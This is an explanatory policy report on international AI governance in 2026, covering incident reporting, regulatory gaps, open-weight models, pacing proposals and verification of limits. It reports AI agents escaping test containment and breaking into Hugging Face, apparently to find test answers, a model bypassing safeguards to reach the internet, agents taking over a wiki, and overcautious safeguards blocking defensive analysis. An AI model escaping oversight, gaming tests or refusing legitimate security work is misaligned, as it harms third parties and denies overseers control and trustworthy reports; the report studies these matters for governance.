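| Risk | What has already happened | What is still a forecast |
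|---|---|---|
| Warnings do not cross borders | European officials relied on a company to tell them about a major incident | A missed warning leads to mass harm |
| Developers choose the laxest jurisdiction | Companies have kept products out of places with strict rules | Leading laboratories move abroad to escape safety laws |
| Open-weight models spread one country's choices | Users everywhere get the safeguards and censorship of the model's home country | Someone uses such a model to cause a catastrophe |
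| Tests do not match | Small differences in method change a model's scores | A dangerous model passes a weak test and spreads |
| Countries have no voice | Foreign users depend on decisions made in Washington | Excluded governments reject safety rules altogether |
| Researchers divide into camps | Americans and Chinese write fewer joint papers than their output predicts | The two sides can no longer agree on what is dangerous |

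### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

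| Date | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Weeks earlier | OpenAI had signs that its models were escaping from test environments, but missed them or failed to act |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, having already told law enforcement |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff found evidence in their own records |
| About 20 July | The two companies discussed the attack for the first time |
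| 21 July | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's own technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), describes the missed signs. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model had attacked it. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, writes that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI said the investigation contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

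European officials heard before the public did. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their incidents privately before announcing them. (Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests.)

National rivalry did not cause the delay. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and OpenAI could not have warned anyone about an attack it had not noticed. The case is better evidence about what happens after a company learns of a failure, when someone has to decide which authorities to tell.

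### Which authorities could act

California, New York and Illinois all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws share a definition of the term with four categories. Three categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

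Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably did not meet all these conditions. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the California office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

European law had a similar gap. The Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, after the attack. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duties, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part, so the exemption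 may not cover the whole incident.

Authorities in the EU and California have nevertheless acted. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It may open formal investigations in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

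| | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Law** | The AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks | General laws on unfair competition and public nuisance |
| **Main question** | Does the Act cover internal testing? | Did OpenAI mislead and endanger the public? |
| **Possible penalties** | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, repayments and loss of profits |
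| **Possible orders** | Corrective measures | A court order to change its practices |

These two proceedings could produce conflicting demands, for example about how OpenAI must isolate its tests. They also treat similar companies differently. An OpenAI spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other American states are also demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says it is dealing with dozens of regulators around the world and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

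Overlap between authorities has had one apparent benefit. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a second authority with its own powers uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

### What a shared system would have changed

A shared reporting system could have identified the source of the attack sooner, though not in time to stop it, because the attack ended before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, but OpenAI apparently began searching its own records only after reading Hugging Face's public notice. An incident office with a contact at every leading developer could have asked all of them to check their records at once.

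Mandatory reporting might also have helped before July. Küsters reports, based on a presentation by OpenAI staff, that an earlier escape by the company's agents went unnoticed for about two months. OpenAI then closed the gaps, but the agents soon found other ways out. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. If all three companies had been required to report failures that caused no serious harm, somebody might have recognised a common problem before it reached another company.

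Such reports would need more detail than the American state laws require, which is little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking how quickly the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what safeguards it would use when it resumed testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants to require developers to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Publication would let outsiders check a company's account, but some details might help attackers, so a confidential report to experts seems safer as a first step.

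Governments would also have to pass the reports on. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that sign agreements to protect it, but some American state laws restrict what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to exchange selected information with close allies, including Britain and the EU. That would have helped in July, but it would leave China out.

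A public list of incidents is a poor substitute. The OECD's international AI incident monitor has an entry for the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), with an AI-generated summary stating that no customer data was stolen. The summary omits Hugging Face's finding about the five customer datasets, although that finding does not prove theft.

### Moving to weaker rules

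A strict safety law makes testing slower or more expensive. A developer could move staff and computers to a country with weaker rules, and other governments might then relax their own laws to keep investment. A convincing threat to leave may have the same effect. Shipping is the usual precedent, because owners can register vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to reduce costs and avoid stricter rules at home.

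There is less evidence of this in AI. Companies have withheld products from markets with strict rules. In 2024, for instance, Meta kept models that handle both images and text out of the EU, in a dispute mainly about data protection. But OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco despite California's 2025 safety law. After the break-in, OpenAI even asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

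Moving also brings less advantage when a law applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the AI Act does. A developer that moves its headquarters to Dubai is still bound by the Act if it wants European customers. Research before release is a more serious weakness, because a company could run its riskiest tests wherever the rules are lightest. OpenAI did not have to move its tests elsewhere, since the law in its home state apparently did not require it to report what happened.

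### Models that no government can recall

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so its decisions and its government's decisions about testing or censorship affect users in other countries who had no say in them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

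If the cybersecurity gap between closed and open models holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year before attackers can download something similar. That is enough time to repair many important systems if their owners hear about the flaws. The delay is much less useful to a small hospital or a foreign water company that no one has warned.

The American government's testing centre compared the safeguards of Chinese and American models in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated more of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims than the American models did. These results do not describe today's Chinese models, as developers have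 since released newer ones, but they are an example of how one country's choices can affect users elsewhere.

American choices also have effects abroad, and the break-in shows that they can cause harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It could run this model on its own computers, so the passwords and other secrets in the attack records never left the company.

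In that case, a Chinese open-weight model helped an American company defend itself against American AI. Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack. A general ban on open weights would remove that option. Governments could instead agree on tests for models before developers release the weights, because safeguards added later cannot be applied to every copy.

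### Tests that do not match

Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one asks different questions, gives the model more time or tries harder to bypass its safeguards. A developer could then quote the more favourable result, and a government without its own specialists would have trouble judging which result is more reliable.

Political mistrust makes this worse. Chinese officials have reason to discount the DeepSeek results, because the centre that produced them is also supposed to protect American companies from foreign regulation. American officials would probably be just as sceptical of a Chinese test of Claude. Such disputes are hard to settle because China is outside the network of AI safety institutes and companies rarely give foreign governments access to unreleased models.

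Different tests can also be useful. An institute that works in Swahili may find a failure that English-language testers missed, and two teams that reach the same answer by different methods provide stronger evidence than one team. Governments therefore do not all need to run the same test, but they do need to publish enough about their methods for others to explain why results differ.

### Countries with no voice

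Most countries use advanced AI that others built. Capri (2026) writes in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the United States and China accounted for more than 70 per cent of AI investment and 61 per cent of AI talent in 2025. Countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany have money and expertise, but they rely on American technology companies to run much of their critical infrastructure. Capri wants these middle powers to build their own safety institutions, and concludes that they must work closely with the American companies to do so.

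This dependence already causes problems, which is why members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about their access to American models. A country can also suffer from a failure at a laboratory it does not regulate, as Australia did when an OpenAI model entered a government health statistics service.

Capri notes that Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, rejects a separate role for middle powers. For Karp, AI safety means that America and its allies win the race. But Australia is an American ally, and the American lead did not keep the model out of Australian systems.

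Influence also varies among the countries that do not build frontier models. The Commission can demand answers from OpenAI because the company does not want to lose the large EU market. Kenya or Paraguay would be much less likely to get a reply if they passed the same law. Such countries gain the most from a forum that all governments can attend, although the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cannot require companies to answer either.

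### A divided research community

Scientists who work together can compare evidence even when their governments are barely talking. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (April 2026), Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel examined whether AI research was splitting into camps. They used a public database to collect 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, along with about 1.2 million other papers that cited them. For each year, they counted how many papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and how often each country's papers cited the other's.

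Raw counts can mislead, because large countries have more links with everyone. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. But France accounted for about 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5 per cent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, these kept each country's number of partners and total volume of joint work or citations, but otherwise shuffled who was linked to whom. They then calculated a score for each pair:

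z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of links varied among the random networks. A score above 2 means two countries worked together clearly more than chance would suggest, and a negative score means they worked together less.

From 2017 to 2021, the United States had scores above 2 with 46 countries, and China with 17. The two did not have such a score with each other. Between 2000 and 2021 they fell further and further below the expected level, in both joint papers and citations. Other leading countries moved in different directions:

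| Trend, 2000 to 2021 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
| Closer to both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands |

These groups do not match diplomatic alliances. South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support, but their researchers still moved towards China. Gallo and colleagues think countries with growing ties to both powers could act as bridges, especially within the EU.

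The word "polarisation" can overstate the results. The number of joint US-Chinese papers kept rising, and the two countries have worked together more than any other pair since 2008. The gap between the actual and expected numbers widened because the expected number rose even faster. Some classifications also depend on the method. Australia moved towards China alone in the main grouping but towards both powers in an alternative calculation.

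Timing is an even bigger problem for the claim that the AI race divides researchers. The gap was growing long before the current race, and the AI papers in the study end in 2021, before the American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Gallo and colleagues infer that the two countries are holding back from cooperation, but their data cannot separate political pressure from other causes, such as language, funding or the growth of domestic research communities. The study also covers AI research in general, so it cannot show whether AI safety researchers have become more divided.

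A division among researchers could still weaken governance. Officials who negotiate about testing need advisers who understand the other side's methods and know whom to ask about them. If fewer people have worked in both countries, such advisers will be harder to find, though Gallo and colleagues did not test this link.

### One central body or many

Governments could respond to all these risks by creating a single international organisation for AI. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered that idea in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, arms and environmental agreements. The advantages they found were that a central body would have more political power than many small ones and would spare governments the cost of attending dozens of meetings, a cost that is hardest on poor countries.

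They also warned that central bodies can be slow and brittle. The first round of talks under the main post-war trade agreement, in 1947, took months, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven years. An AI organisation designed in 2020 would have had to adapt to chatbots within three years and to autonomous agents soon afterwards. Separate institutions can act as soon as a few members agree, as the AI safety institutes did when they began joint testing.

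A central body also has to choose between broad membership and strict rules, since strict rules drive some countries away. The New Delhi declaration attracted almost everyone by requiring very little. When talks stall in one forum, governments can sometimes make progress in another. In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban landmines left the UN talks, where decisions required consensus, and agreed on a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries have joined it. But a state can switch forums just as easily to avoid strict rules.

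Another advantage of having many rule-makers is that they can try different rules, and the break-in provides an unexpected argument for doing so. Three American states had copied the same definition of a reportable incident, so all three laws had the same gap. If one state had required companies to report escapes that caused no physical harm, officials would have had a working alternative to study. The usual reply is that experiments are acceptable only if their failures stay local. A weak rule on AI in job applications mostly harms people in the place that adopted it, but a weak rule on testing agents can harm people anywhere.

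It may also be harder for one industry or government to capture many institutions than to capture one. A company could weaken a test everywhere by persuading a single world regulator, but today it would have to persuade regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing. However, large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists in all those places, while campaign groups and small countries usually cannot. Having many regulators therefore protects best against capture when each has enough staff to reach its own conclusions.

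Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a good central body could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate institutions learned to coordinate. By late 2026 the institutions had done so only in part. The testing institutes were comparing methods, but the authorities investigating OpenAI had announced no joint inquiry.

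Aviation offers a compromise that would not need a world regulator. Küsters points out that aviation has independent investigators who examine accidents in test flights as well as normal operations. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens usually leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered can take part. Each country still enforces its own laws.

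An AI version would have let European and American experts examine the July break-in together while the Commission and California pursued their separate cases. But an investigation can start only after someone notices the incident, and an AI incident may be easier to miss than a plane crash. In a separate episode, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI later filed a report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

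## Proposals to slow down together

An investigation can begin only after something has gone wrong. In 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories proposed acting earlier by pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. Sceptics reply that nobody will slow down while rivals keep going. Whether they are right depends partly on how much each side fears a catastrophe compared with losing the race.

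### When a state would choose to stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a state would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. A pause is temporary, and a state that pauses may still build superintelligence first. If it does, its system is safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that people lose control of its system, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's payoff is:

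- 1 if it wins safely
- 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- −C if people lose control of either side's system, because the catastrophe harms both.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the bitterest enemies consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In the present model, C can be any size, so even bitter enemies can fear a disaster much more than a defeat.

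Two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), where σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is 0.1, the chance is 82 per cent.

Suppose W is 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. If its rival is already racing, pausing is much less attractive, because the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. It is then the better choice only if C is above about 8.9. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these expected payoffs for one of the two states:

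| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. When C is 4, they are in a stag hunt, and each does best by copying the other. When C is 10, each should pause regardless of what the other does.

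For unequal states, let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, let s be the safety level of a state that races (0.85 here), and let B be (1 − s)/σ. Pausing is at least as good as racing if:

- the rival pauses and C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1
- the rival races and C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

A leader has a smaller q than a laggard, so it is willing to pause at a lower C and can end up pausing alone. For example, if C is 2 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

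A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less of an advantage, so a leading state could help by credibly promising to share the benefits. Uncertainty about the technology also makes a pause easier to sustain. Doubling the uncertainty parameter σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states, from 1.6 to about 0.8 and from 8.9 to about 2.2.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all the danger. A real pause might end before anyone learned how to control superintelligence, which would make it less valuable. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may put short-term interests first.

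In practice, what matters is governments' estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes as evidence that concern is rising. The polls are still relevant, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The official evidence is out of date, since Trump revoked the order and the American and British institutes dropped "Safety" from their names.

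*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual case for racing defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. But a state that accepted both assumptions and saw its rival about to win would have reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. They see the situation as a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) and think cooperation is achievable. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

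This is a good reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive military advantage. It is weaker against people who expect AI to bring mainly commercial gains, since they have no reason to fear a pre-emptive attack. Believing in a decisive advantage also does not guarantee a trust dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states with the maximum winner's advantage are still in a prisoner's dilemma if they rate the harm to themselves from a catastrophe below about 1.6.

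### What developers promised and what they asked of others

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The danger is that each new model could speed up work on the next until people can no longer check what they are building.

The next month, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow this process. The statement does not call for an immediate slowdown or commit the signatories' employers to anything. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, who had by then moved to another AI company.

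Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. In 2023, he had seen little sense in a pause, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

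His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

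Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised access for outside evaluators too. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

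In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly due to the need for better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, and no security incident prompted it. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

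On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards. The limits would bind OpenAI only once developers or a government had agreed what they should be.

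| Proposal in 2026 | What the company does itself | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Staff petition, July | Nothing | American support for tools to slow AI |
| Amodei, September | Admits embedded evaluators | The same access elsewhere, common limits, talks with China |
| Altman, September | Promises access for evaluators | A slower pace across the industry |
| Amodei, November | Delays pretraining; tries a 14-day wait | A federal law with five elements |
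| OpenAI, November | Publishes data on its pretraining | Shared limits and standards |
| Anthropic, December | Publishes similar data | Agreement on several measures |

There is no legal penalty for failing to take any of the steps in the middle column. In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about new promises. Anthropic has already begun working with the evaluators, who make the new promises easier to check. The delay is also a real sacrifice in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, it applies to pretraining, so Anthropic can still improve its existing models.

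### How to measure a limit

Earlier in November, Pachocki had suggested a way to define OpenAI's limits. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers often express this loss as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token (a word or part of a word). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If Pachocki is using natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.

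Under this proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond a set level of perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, even though they would help competitors see where the company stood (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

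Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three faults with a limit based on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.

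Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could increase the danger, because Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Kaplan also wants developers to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

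Even comparing two companies' figures is difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into smaller pieces than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per piece. A careless comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this quite easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

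Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would treat any text containing a Z as impossible. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They still support a limit on perplexity, since companies could improve a flawed standard over time and would at least have started to coordinate.

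### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement between states would need verification, and some parts of AI development are much easier to check than others:

| What to check | What outsiders can already do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Follow sales by the few companies that make the best ones; estimate a chip's location from signal delays | A complete count that includes smuggled chips |
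| Data centres | Find large sites from satellite images and electricity use | A way to tell from outside what the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Inspect code, data and records if the developer allows it | A proven method that works at full scale without exposing secrets |
| Better training methods | Question staff and observe research from inside | A reliable way to find discoveries a company is holding back |

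Satellite images can show that a country is building a huge data centre, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both cases. Researchers have proposed cryptographic records of training and special hardware that would confirm what a chip had computed, but nobody has shown that these work for a frontier model against someone determined to cheat.

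Embedded evaluators can see much more. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Auditors checking a perplexity limit would also have to read a company's training code and data, and perhaps train its model further to bring out hidden abilities.

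This kind of access is already hard to arrange between American companies. Chatham House thinks China would not accept access that exposes model weights and training processes, and an American laboratory would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. Rival states might more readily agree to count chips and monitor electricity use. But a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If so, a limit on computing power would be the easiest to verify but would miss much of the progress it was meant to slow.

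### Who would gain from a slowdown

Opponents say a slowdown rewards whoever ignores it. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, which warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

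Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, so a six-week delay is a small risk. But in September he hoped to gain a year or two, and American companies could not wait that long by themselves and be sure of staying ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making AI safe will take many years and therefore require a deal with China. He would pause AI research immediately to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

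Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown but may not use them, a company that breaks the agreement could very quickly catch up to where AI progress would have been without the slowdown. Someone could also steal the discoveries and use them. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into new methods, although inspectors would find this the hardest activity to observe.

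Amodei's plan combines talks on safety with strict controls on chip exports to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Chinese officials could reasonably see the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

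In the moratorium model, holding China back could make an agreement harder or easier, depending on how much each state fears losing control of AI, represented by C. If two states are equally matched and the winner's advantage is at its maximum, each will keep to a mutual pause when its C is at least 1.6. If one state would win the race 88 per cent of the time, the laggard will keep to the pause only when its C is at least about 3.6. Above that level the lead helps, because the leader will pause without waiting for the laggard, who then has no reason to race. Holding China back is therefore most likely to prevent a deal if Chinese leaders are only moderately worried about losing control of AI.

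Others suspect a commercial motive. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. A slowdown could suit companies that already have the best models and want to spend less on replacing them.

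Support from competitors is weak evidence against this suspicion, because Altman runs another leading company and Elon Musk, who also endorsed the September essay, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Companies' support for rules that go against their own interests is better evidence. In November Amodei said that states should generally remain free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal one, and that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits.

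### Whether agreement needs a crisis

In March 2026, before any of these proposals, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only after a crisis. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster led to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to stricter international rules on how much capital banks must hold.

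Wilkinson and colleagues argue that whether a crisis produces good rules depends on four things: whether people see the event as a shared danger, whether anyone is accepted as having the authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players' interests align. The financial crisis met these conditions unusually well. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble had spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place. But poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, even though the crisis had harmed them too.

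The break-in at Hugging Face met the conditions much less well. Amodei treated it as a warning to the whole industry, but it injured nobody and did little economic damage, and no Chinese company or ministry was among the known victims. The European Commission had legal powers it could use, while the American government relied on voluntary arrangements. The incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and it led to investigations and a lawsuit. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months. The break-in had produced no binding international rule by early December, nearly five months after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

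These events are consistent with the Chatham House thesis but do not prove it, because the effect of a large incident cannot be inferred from a small one. Some cooperation has also started without a disaster. China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States in May, two months before the break-in, and the Council of Europe negotiated its treaty without a crisis. But that treaty is not yet in force, and the dialogue has produced no limit on frontier models, so the thesis still looks plausible for the agreements that would constrain the leading powers most.

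Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous even if the thesis is right, because governments might mistake a severe AI failure for an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing treaty texts in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency, and developing ways to shut down a dangerous model quickly. They also recommend diplomatic back-channels, and the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could serve as one.
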